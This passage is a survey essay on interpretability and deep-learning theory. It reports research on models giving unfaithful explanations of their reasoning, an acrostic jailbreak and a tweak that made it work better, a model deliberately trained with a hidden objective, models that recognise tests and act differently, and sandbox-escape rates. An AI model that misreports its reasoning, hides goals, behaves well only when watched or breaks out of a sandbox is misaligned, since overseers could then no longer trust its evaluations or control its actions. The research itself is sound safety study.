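A behavioral test would have given the model full marks for both its correct answer and its sensible explanation. It also wouldn't have shown how widely the model uses this mechanism. The same last-digit feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements and in a citation of a journal's 36th volume, where the model had to predict the year of publication. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

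The false explanation of the addition did no harm, but people also rely on models' accounts of themselves when much more is at stake. Levine notes that the investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face worked from transcripts in which the agents reasoned in words. The addition example is weaker evidence against such transcripts than it may seem, because the model gave its explanation after answering, while reasoning written before an answer can be part of how the model reaches it.

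### Reasoning backward from a hint

Lindsey and colleagues also studied reasoning written before the answer, and found both accurate and misleading cases. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that the model used the square root of 64, as its written steps indicated. Another problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. When the user said they had worked out the answer as 4, the model divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine, which is actually about 0.76. When the user gave no hint, the model's written steps described using a calculator, which it didn't have.

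Someone who read only the written steps would have seen an ordinary calculation that agreed with the user. But a behavioral test could have exposed the problem in this case. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's steps led to the new suggestion each time. On the square root problem, the model kept getting the right result whatever the user suggested. The graph also showed how the hint reached the answer, but not why the model relied on the hint, because the method doesn't trace how the model chooses which earlier words to attend to.

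### Why the model invents facts

Chatbots sometimes make up an answer instead of admitting that they don't know. Lindsey and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, rather than only when something signals that the model lacks the knowledge. Features for familiar people and topics suppress this group.

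Researchers compared how a model answered two questions about which sport a person plays. For Michael Jordan, a familiar name, "known answer" features suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model said basketball. For Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, nothing suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model declined to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess.

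The mechanism fails when the model recognizes a name but hasn't learned the requested fact. When the model was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active. When the researchers inhibited them strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

Behavioral tests can measure how often a model invents facts, and could show that it does so for some names and not others. The internal finding suggests a reason and a better test, which is to ask for obscure facts about famous people. The account is incomplete, though, because activating the "unknown name" features didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity to have interesting effects.

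A study of a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) similarly led to a new behavioral test. The user hid a dangerous word in the initials of other words. The model put the word together letter by letter without representing its meaning, so its refusal features had little to respond to. It began to comply and stopped only at the start of the next sentence. The graph suggested that new sentences gave the model the opportunity to refuse. The researchers tested this by telling the model to leave out punctuation, and the jailbreak became somewhat more effective.

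### A model with a hidden objective

These defects were all unintended, but in 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues deliberately built a model with a hidden objective to test whether auditors could discover it. The objective was to exploit biases in reward models, the networks that score answers during training. They first trained the model on invented documents that described such biases, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on some of the biases and penalized it for mentioning them. The model also began to act on biases that appeared only in the documents, so it had learned a general policy of pleasing reward models.

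Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read the replies, and did not find it. This is good evidence for giving auditors access to weights and training data, but weaker evidence for interpretability. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also tried to provoke the model into revealing its objective and searched the training data, which contained the invented documents.

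Lindsey and colleagues later studied how the objective worked inside the model. They found a feature that represented the biases in the fictional study. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the topic, but in only one of the same 100 texts when they were presented without the conversation format. The biases had become part of how the model played the assistant.

Suppressing such features weakened the behavior. Before suppression, when asked about law schools, the model added advice to call the emergency services in 42% of 50 samples and to vote in 56%. Suppression reduced these rates to 6% and 0%. The model's habit of putting chocolate in recipes depended much less on these features, apparently because training had also taught it to do this directly.

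Testers who saw only the model's answers would have noticed strange habits, such as recommending chocolate in soup. They could easily have treated each habit as a separate quirk and trained it away, leaving the objective in place. But Lindsey and colleagues had an easier task than real auditors, since they already knew the objective.

### Words that a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a newer method to list the concepts that a model could put into words at a given moment, even if it doesn't. They call it the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measure how a small change in activity would alter the model's final layer, both at the current word and at later ones. They average the results over 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers, J. For any activity h at that layer,

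word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where norm rescales the activity, W is the model's own table for turning final activity into scores for words, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are the ones that this activity would, on average, make the model more likely to say at some point. Averaging matters because it separates a general readiness to mention something from the way the activity happens to be used in one prompt.

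When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. Meanwhile, the lens showed the words "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the reply. The model also seems to use such representations for some of its reasoning. After the researchers suppressed them, it could still speak fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning that it didn't write out.

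The lens also helped with models deliberately trained to misbehave. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one inclined to write malicious code. Testers reading that code might find the flaw, but they couldn't tell from the code alone whether the model had represented it as a trick or made a mistake.

People outside Anthropic can try the method on public models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example. The lens mostly finds concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its output is largely noise in about the first third of the layers. A model could therefore have a hidden intention that the lens doesn't detect.

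### Models that recognize a test

In some safety tests, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognized the scenario as a test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it hadn't before. Good behavior in a test is poor evidence of safety if it depends on the model recognizing the test.

Behavioral testing can detect this recognition only when a model mentions it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most of the open-weight models in its survey almost never mentioned it. It also finds that a plausible task matters more than a realistic surrounding scenario, which is useful for test designers to know.

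Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, tried to recover a model's normal behavior in a case where they already knew what that behavior was. They trained a model to add type hints, which are optional annotations in Python code, more often in tests than in real use. They then steered it away from recognizing tests, using a direction they had calculated from the model as it was before this training. During tests, the steered model wrote code as it did in real use. The habit was harmless and the researchers had trained it deliberately, so the result doesn't prove that steering would uncover a dangerous habit that arose by accident.

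Anthropic has used similar methods on its models before release. Hua summarizes its September 2025 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which features related to testing became more active over the later stages of training. Suppressing them made the model mention tests less often and sometimes made it misbehave more often. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, says this is consistent with the model behaving well partly because it recognized the tests, but cautions that the causes aren't settled. A feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" may also have other functions, and suppressing it could make a model less careful in general.

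Suppression had less dramatic effects on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. The model's system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) describes modest increases in some kinds of misbehavior, mainly going along with harmful instructions and misuse. Results on other tests changed little. Anthropic concluded that the model might take part in misuse more often in real use than its tests suggested. But it also offered a more reassuring explanation. Asking "is this a test?" may be one of the ways the model spots misuse, and it would do the same with real users. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these passages and remarks that it shouldn't be hard to find out which explanation is right. Suppression also made the model say less about being tested, but its unspoken recognition of tests changed little.

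Anthropic also looked for unspoken recognition of tests in Opus 4.6, using a method from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). One copy of a model describes internal activity in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the descriptions have to carry information about the activity, but nothing in the training requires them to be true. During the audit before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated its situation as a test without saying so. Without seeing the training data, automated auditors using this method could also uncover misalignment that had been deliberately introduced into a test model. The human teams that succeeded in 2025 had access to the training data.

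Models now recognize tests more often. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had an automated investigator examine the model's internal activity during behavioral tests and a second model judge the results. In 43% of the transcripts, the judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures. The table shows them beside results from a separate set of tests, which Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes. In those tests, Anthropic gave the models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them. The models could solve most of the tasks only by breaking out.

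| Model | Test recognition influenced a choice | Used files or credentials from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

The table offers little evidence that the newer models stayed in the sandbox only because they recognized the test. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had almost the same rate of recognition but very different rates of escape. That explanation remains possible, though, because the recognition and escape rates come from different tests, and a model may recognize one kind of test more easily than the other.

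The bigger gap is that the 43% doesn't show what the model would have done had it not suspected a test. The suspicion may have made it behave better, or it may have led the model to take a harmful step because it thought the consequences weren't real. In 2026, one of Anthropic's models took such a step after convincing itself that a real system was a simulation. On the LessWrong forum, cheema complains that the system card gives almost no estimate of the effect's direction or size, so readers can't tell how much to adjust their confidence in the tests. The criticism is fair, particularly as Anthropic had already published suppression results for earlier models.

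### Did developers act on the findings?

Most of the findings came too late to affect a release or concerned models that nobody meant to release. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024, five months before Lindsey and colleagues published their study of it. The model with the hidden objective was built for an exercise. Gurnee and colleagues, however, used their findings to design a new training method, which improved a model's behavior in their experiments.

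Models' ability to recognize tests is the finding most closely tied to release decisions, because Anthropic looked for it before releasing Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.2. According to Help Net Security, the company acknowledged that Mythos 5.2's suspicion of tests makes its behavior in real use harder to predict, but still assessed the risk of unsafe behavior in high-stakes situations as low. So the interpretability evidence has made Anthropic more cautious in what it claims for its tests, but there is little public sign that this evidence has delayed or stopped a release.

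Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 did raise the company's overall estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low", but for a different reason. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the year's agent incidents. Anthropic had found its own incidents by reviewing test records.

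## How far can interpretability findings be trusted?

An interpretability finding is easy to believe when it matches what people expect, even if it has little to do with what the network learned. A heat map that highlights a bird looks right to anyone who would have looked at the bird, and a feature labelled "Texas" looks right if it is active on sentences about Texas. To check whether a finding reflects what the network learned, researchers can apply the same method to a network that has learned nothing, or to one whose workings they already know.

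### Heat maps of random networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran two tests on common kinds of heat map. In the first, they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, until no learned weights remained. In the second, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of them, then compared the heat maps with those of networks trained on the true labels. If a heat map explains how a network recognizes a bird, it should change a great deal in both tests.

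Guided backpropagation works out how each pixel affects the score but discards negative values on the way back through the layers. Its maps hardly changed when the weights became random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM, also failed this test, while plain gradients and GradCAM alone passed.

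Some methods multiply each pixel's value by its gradient:

relevance of a pixel = pixel value × gradient

Where a pixel's value is zero, as in the black background of a handwritten digit, its relevance is zero whatever the weights are. The digit's shape therefore shows up in the map even if the gradients are meaningless. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird in the map of a photograph after randomizing several blocks of layers. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, had lost any relation to the original ones almost as soon as the randomization began. Someone checking the map by eye could easily have missed this change.

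The horse classifier's heat maps were made with layer-wise relevance propagation, one version of which is equivalent to this multiplication in certain common networks. The researchers confirmed their finding about the horse pictures by removing and adding the source tag, so the equivalence doesn't undermine it.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticizes the tests, showing that their results depend on the task. When the pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. It passed this modified test, so failing the original one doesn't make a method useless for every purpose. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports part of the original result, since the methods that left gradients unmodified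 were all sensitive to randomization. Nobody knows what the correct map would be for ordinary photographs.

### Do autoencoders find the network's own features?

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, because they can reproduce a network's activity exactly with features that don't match the concepts it represents. Suppose the activity is (3, 4) because the network represents one concept with strength 3 along the direction (1, 0) and another with strength 4 along (0, 1). An autoencoder could reproduce this activity with a single feature of strength 5 along (0.6, 0.8), which matches neither concept. That description is sparser, so training will tend to favor it if the two concepts usually occur together in this ratio.

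Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how many features autoencoders recover when the true features are known. They generated artificial activity from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of features and level of sparsity. In their more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activity. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features, recovered 43%. Rare features are most likely to matter if a model misbehaves only occasionally.

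They also trained autoencoders on real language models while fixing some of the autoencoder's parts at random values, or keeping them close to those values. The partly random versions scored almost as well as the fully trained ones on standard measures:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions of features predict when they are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
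| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This comparison is a little less damaging than it looks. In one of the partly random designs, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A direction of length 1 can meet this condition and still have a learned component of length 0.6, so training could still change it substantially. But the result does show that high scores on these measures don't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

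Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the language model instead. They replaced the weights of Pythia models (up to 6.9 billion parameters) with noise of the same average size and spread, and trained autoencoders on the resulting activity. A language model described each feature, and they tested whether the description could be used to identify the words that activated the feature. In the larger models, the scores for random and trained networks were often similar.

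A likely reason is that text has patterns of its own, which a random network partly preserves. If the same word always produces similar activity, an autoencoder can find a feature for that word, and a description of the feature will be accurate without revealing anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues did find one difference in later layers, where features in trained models responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those in random models stayed tied to one or a few words.

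### Training the autoencoder again

If sparse autoencoders found a model's true features, two trained from different starting points should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched the features of pairs of autoencoders and counted two features as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The autoencoders shared 42% of their features for Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features each, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 each. Across nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of features appeared in only one, and some of those had clear, accurate descriptions.

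Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most of the features that recurred in almost every run were also the useful ones. Removing them hurt the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable features did. The unstable features often responded to fragments of words or punctuation, but as a group they covered much the same region of activity in each run, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane.

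This makes instability less worrying for most purposes, but stable features aren't necessarily correct, since an autoencoder might return the same wrong ones every time. The TopK design did best at recovering known features in Korznikov and colleagues' test, yet Paulo and Belrose found it less stable than an older design.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team used autoencoders to try to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including new jailbreaks unlike the prompts used in training. Autoencoder features did worse than linear probes, which also take less compute. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on the work, reports that the team had expected interpretable features to be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. The team then gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

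Probes are well suited to detecting harmful intent, because people can supply labelled examples. Autoencoders are meant to be most useful when nobody knows what to look for, as with the "toxic persona" feature that OpenAI's researchers found in misaligned models. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods also did about as well as autoencoders at spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality data, tasks closer to open-ended exploration. They didn't rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

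### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

If researchers know where a model stores a fact, it seems obvious that they should edit the model there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with causal tracing, a method for locating facts. One first corrupts the subject of a sentence with noise, so that the model can't recall the fact. In one example, this cut the probability of "Seattle" as the Space Needle's city from 0.923 to 0.001. One then restores the original activity in a few neighboring layers and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

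tracing effect = (restored − noised) / (original − noised)

If the restored layers brought the probability back to 0.47, the effect would be about 0.51.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and used the editing method ROME to replace each fact with a false one at nine different layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in how well the edit worked. Adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits tended to be slightly less successful when the tracing effect was stronger (a correlation of −0.13).

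ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Although the choice of layer explained much less of the variance in these experiments, 58.5% on average, tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

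They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model has built up in others. Causal tracing may still correctly show where the information passes through the model, but the best place to intervene may be elsewhere. Their results concern short factual statements in fairly small models, but more generally, a successful edit doesn't prove that researchers have found where the model stores the fact.

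### Thousands of explanations for one small network

More than one explanation of a network may pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in several ways, such as by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or by checking for each input whether it is 1 while the other is 0.

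The network was small enough for the researchers to search exhaustively for explanations. They found 85 circuits (parts of the network) that gave the right answers on their own. Each circuit's units could be interpreted as logical operations in about 536 ways on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total. The researchers then took two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. They tested each place by changing internal values and checking whether the output changed as it would if the network were running that algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

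Larger networks had more circuit interpretations, with the median number rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. This is mildly encouraging because language models learn many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

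They acknowledge that these networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why. They also consider the reply that people don't need a unique explanation as long as the one they have lets them predict and control the network. That reply is reasonable for "exclusive or", which has only four possible inputs, but two explanations of a language model could fit every tested prompt and still give different predictions for an untested one.

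Explanations of language models are also less complete. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, an analysis may find one real pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behavior. Most methods for finding circuits explain how a model chooses a single word or part of a word, but a plan to deceive someone might unfold over thousands of words.

### Four assumptions that need a theory

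Simon and colleagues list four often unstated assumptions that guide interpretability research. They want a theory of deep learning to make these assumptions precise and, where necessary, challenge them. The right-hand column gives evidence that would count against each one.

| Assumption | What it means | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Linear representation | Features correspond to directions in the network's activity | The model uses a concept that separate directions can't capture, such as days of the week arranged in a circle |
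| Locality | A feature or circuit occupies a limited part of the network | No small part can produce the behavior, and removing any one part makes little difference |
| Sparsity | Each feature or circuit matters for only a small fraction of inputs | An accurate account of the model needs features that matter for most inputs |
| Compositionality | Complex computations are combinations of simpler ones | Researchers understand the parts and their connections but still can't predict what happens when they change several at once |

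Each assumption probably holds only in some cases. Probes and steering often work, which supports linear representation, but Paulo and Belrose cite research suggesting that some features are irreducibly nonlinear. If so, autoencoders might learn a different linear approximation in each training run, which would help explain why their features vary. Heap and colleagues expect concepts in language to be sparse but doubt that this is always true of board games. The experiment in which researchers swapped Claude's "Texas" features for "California" ones gives some support to compositionality, though it involved only a simple two-step case.

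Simon and colleagues hope to derive the conditions under which each assumption holds, starting from the training process and the data. They also want a formal definition of a feature. Without one, researchers can't say precisely what it would mean for an autoencoder to find all of a model's features.

### Interventions and known answers

Interpretability researchers have good replies to some of these criticisms. Interventions are much better evidence than a plausible label. If researchers had been wrong about how Claude finds state capitals, they probably wouldn't have correctly predicted "Sacramento". But some intervention tests are easier to pass. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders made targeted changes as well as trained ones did, and Hase and colleagues could edit facts almost anywhere in the network. An intervention is most convincing when researchers predict a specific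 new output, and changing random features or other locations doesn't produce it.

Another good check is to test a method where researchers already know the answer, such as on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial activity or on models trained to have a hidden objective or to behave differently during tests. Such tests can support a method as well as discredit it. The TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the artificial features when all of them were equally common. However, Korznikov and colleagues built the activity as a sparse sum of directions, so success shows only that a method works if two of the four assumptions are true. A flaw that researchers put into a model may also be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

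### Useful tools or full explanations?

Interpretability researchers disagree about how to respond to these results. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, helped found the field and once hoped to fully reverse-engineer models. In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said that the most ambitious version of interpretability is probably dead. He said that full understanding "hasn't really panned out" and that he sees no realistic way for it to provide robust guarantees. He still thinks interpretability has produced results useful for safety.

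His team announced a change of direction in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They recommend choosing problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measuring progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for those problems. They also advise researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes or reading a model's written reasoning, and to design new ones only when those fail. The experiment on harmful intent illustrates why simple methods are worth trying, since a comparison with probes revealed a weakness that measures of reconstruction had missed.

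Supporters of more ambitious work object that useful knowledge often comes from research with no obvious use. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before they had developed them. This is true, but people remember Newton and Darwin because they succeeded, and the argument gives no way to tell which open-ended projects will succeed. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* makes the more modest claim that it is reasonable to keep pursuing an ambitious version of autoencoders, as long as nobody takes this to mean that current ones work well.

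*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes judging interpretability tools by a chosen performance measure. A model's score on a proxy task can improve for reasons that won't carry over to more capable models. This pragmatic approach is clearly better for a task such as filtering harmful prompts, because developers can measure success and keep measuring it. It is less useful for determining whether a model has any hidden objective, because no proxy task covers every objective a model might have.

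### Can interpretability replace a theory?

Developers can use interpretability to find faults without a theory of deep learning. A heat map, a feature or a probe only has to suggest where to look. Developers lose some time if the suggestion is wrong, but they can confirm a real problem by testing the model's behavior, as the researchers did with the horse pictures.

It is much harder to use interpretability to show that a model has no fault. An auditor who finds no deceptive feature has to know that the method would have found one, even if it was rare, nonlinear or spread across the network. Korznikov and colleagues' results suggest that current autoencoders could easily miss a rare feature. The auditor's confidence would therefore depend on the four assumptions. Nobody yet knows when they hold, so this is the use of interpretability that most needs a theory.

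Interpretability also can't replace theory as a way to make predictions, because researchers can examine a network only after at least some training, and what they learn about one network may not apply to the next. Simon and colleagues hope that a theory will explain how internal mechanisms form during training, much as evolution explains the structure of living things. They expect interpretability to remain necessary, because a mathematical account of training would be too low-level to show on its own what a network's features mean.

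## Have theory-based changes made training more dependable?

Theorists have also tried to improve training by working out from principles how to build or adjust a network, then testing whether the change helps. Most of the changes engineers have adopted are meant to prevent failed training runs. A run can fail because the numbers inside the network grow too large for the computer to represent, because they shrink until the weights stop changing, or because the loss suddenly jumps. A failed run of a large language model can waste a lot of expensive computing time.

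A change can work even if the theory behind it is wrong. Later experiments contradicted the explanations for some of these methods, but engineers kept using the methods successfully.

### How large should the starting weights be?

The spread of a network's random starting weights determines whether a signal survives its passage through the layers. The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose a unit has n inputs, and its weights have a mean of zero and don't depend on the inputs. Then

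variance of the unit's sum = n × variance of the weights × average squared input

Many networks then replace negative sums with zero. About half of the sums are negative, so this halves the average squared value that the next layer receives:

variance at one layer = ½ × n × variance of the weights × variance at the layer before

Each layer multiplies the variance of the signal by some factor. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio derived a rule that sets the variance of the weights to about 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to each unit, but they assumed that units pass on their sums unchanged. When units replace negative sums with zero, the rule halves the variance at each layer, leaving about 10⁻¹⁵ of the original after 50 layers. Gradients shrink in the same way as they travel back, so the early layers hardly learn. If the factor were 1.5, the variance would grow more than 600 million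 times over 50 layers.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, chose the variance that makes the factor exactly 1:

½ × n × variance of the weights = 1, so variance of the weights = 2/n

For a unit with 512 inputs, the weights then have a standard deviation of 0.0625.

Engineers knew about the problem before they had this theory. Many drew the starting weights with a fixed standard deviation, such as 0.01, and had trouble training image networks with more than about eight convolutional layers. One team avoided this by training a shallower network first and reusing its weights in the deeper one. Kaiming He and colleagues calculated that the gradient in one of that team's networks became about 17,000 times too small as it passed back from the tenth convolutional layer to the second.

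They then tested their correction. A 30-layer network learned with the new rule but made no progress with the old one. A 22-layer network learned with either, but started improving earlier with the new rule. The correction didn't make networks more accurate. At 14 layers, the error rate was 33.8% with the new rule and 33.9% with the old. The 30-layer network trained with the new rule had a higher error rate, 38.6%.

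The derivation describes a network only before training starts, because the weights depend on the data from the first step onward. Within that limit, it has held up well. It explains an old failure, provides a one-line algebraic fix, and predicts which networks will have the problem.

### Batch normalization and its mistaken explanation

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, also started from a theory. When the early layers of a network change during training, the later layers receive inputs with a different distribution and have to readjust. Ioffe and Szegedy called this internal covariate shift and thought it slowed training. To reduce it, they standardized each unit's value x over the small batch of examples in each training step:

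new value = γ × (x − batch mean) / batch standard deviation + β

Here γ and β are numbers that the network learns, so it can undo the standardization where that helps. They tried the method on a version of the image classifier Inception:

| Network | Steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Batch normalization only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
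| Also 5 times the learning rate and other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| Also 30 times the learning rate and other changes | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The original network, which lacked batch normalization, couldn't use the higher learning rates. At five times its usual rate, its weights grew too large for the computer to represent. Batch normalization therefore made training more dependable as well as faster, and it soon became standard.

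Their direct evidence for the explanation was much thinner. It consisted mainly of plots from a small digit classifier, in which the inputs to one typical unit varied less during training with batch normalization. In his 2017 "alchemy" speech, Ali Rahimi cited this explanation as an example of a claim the field had accepted without a theorem or a proper experiment.

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) ran the missing test of the original explanation, that batch normalization helps by keeping each layer's inputs stable. They added random noise after each batch normalization layer and changed the noise's mean and spread at every step, which made the layers' inputs less stable than in a network without batch normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than one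 without it, though training should have suffered badly if that explanation were right. The same amount of noise stopped a network without batch normalization from training at all.

They also tried a definition of internal covariate shift closer to the original intuition. They compared each layer's gradient before and after the earlier layers' weights were updated. By this measure, networks with batch normalization often had at least as much shift as networks without it.

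Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, so that a gradient remains reliable over a longer step. In their measurements, the gradient changed far less along the direction of a step when the network used batch normalization, in places almost 100 times less. They also proved, under certain assumptions, that the method makes the loss smoother. Other kinds of normalization did so too and worked about as well, even though some of them made the layers' inputs less stable. Smoothness may not be the whole explanation, since *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) attributes batch normalization's speed at least partly to how it separates the length of a weight vector from its direction, which lets training adjust each separately.

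In this case the theory came before the success and was probably wrong. It was still useful because it led Ioffe and Szegedy to a method they might not have tried otherwise. But engineers who trusted the explanation would have wrongly concluded, for example, that a method that makes layer inputs less stable must slow training.

### Copying settings from a small network to a large one

Trying many learning rates on a very large model takes too much compute, so developers would like to find the best one on a small model and copy it. This often fails when the network is set up in the usual way. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and found that the best learning rate shifted about tenfold as they increased the width from 256 units to 8,192. When they used the narrowest network's best rate on the widest network, training either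 failed or gave very poor results.

They explain the shift with a much simpler network. An input of 1 goes to n hidden units through weights U and from there to a single output through weights V, with no nonlinear function. The output is V · U, meaning the sum of the products of matching weights. In the usual setup, the weights in U have a variance of 1 and those in V a variance of 1/n. One training step adds θU to V and θV to U, where θ is a number that depends on the error. Leaving out a smaller term, the output changes by

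change ≈ θ × (U · U) + θ × (V · V)

U · U is the sum of n squares that average 1, so it is about n, while V · V is about 1. If θ is 0.1, the output changes by about 26 at a width of 256 and by about 819 at a width of 8,192. A lower learning rate for the whole network would prevent such large changes, but U would then hardly change, because its updates are already small.

Maximal update parametrization, or μP, gives each layer its own starting scale and learning rate, chosen so that every layer changes as much as possible without blowing up. In the simple network, it lowers the variance of V to 1/n², divides the learning rate for V by n and multiplies the rate for U by n. V · V is now about 1/n, so

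change ≈ (θ / n) × (U · U) + (θ × n) × (V · V) ≈ θ + θ

With θ at 0.1, the output changes by about 0.2 at any width.

Here the theory clearly came before the practical use. Greg Yang and Edward Hu published μP in 2021, after looking for a way to let a network's width go to infinity while it still learned features. Yang and colleagues then compared three ways of choosing the settings for a large model. In the table, higher scores are better for translation, and lower scores are better for BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters.

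| Task | Tuned on the large model, or published settings | Copied from a small standard model | Copied from a small μP model |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation (best score) | 35.45 | Training diverged | 35.53 |
| English–German translation (best score) | 25.69 | Training diverged | 26.42 |
| BERT-large (test loss) | 1.731 | Training diverged | 1.683 |

The largest test used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. The researchers tuned the settings on a model with about 40 million parameters, 168 times smaller, and copied them to the large model. The search used 7% as much compute as training the large model. With the copied settings, the large model had a loss of 1.98 on held-out text, compared with 2.03 for a new run with the original settings, and it performed about as well overall as the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.

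We can't tell how much of the improvement in that comparison came from μP, because the runs differed in other ways. The new run with the original settings used a different form of attention by mistake. The μP model diverged repeatedly because of numerical problems, which the better settings didn't prevent, so the researchers had to train it with more precise arithmetic than the other runs.

### Does the theory explain why copying works?

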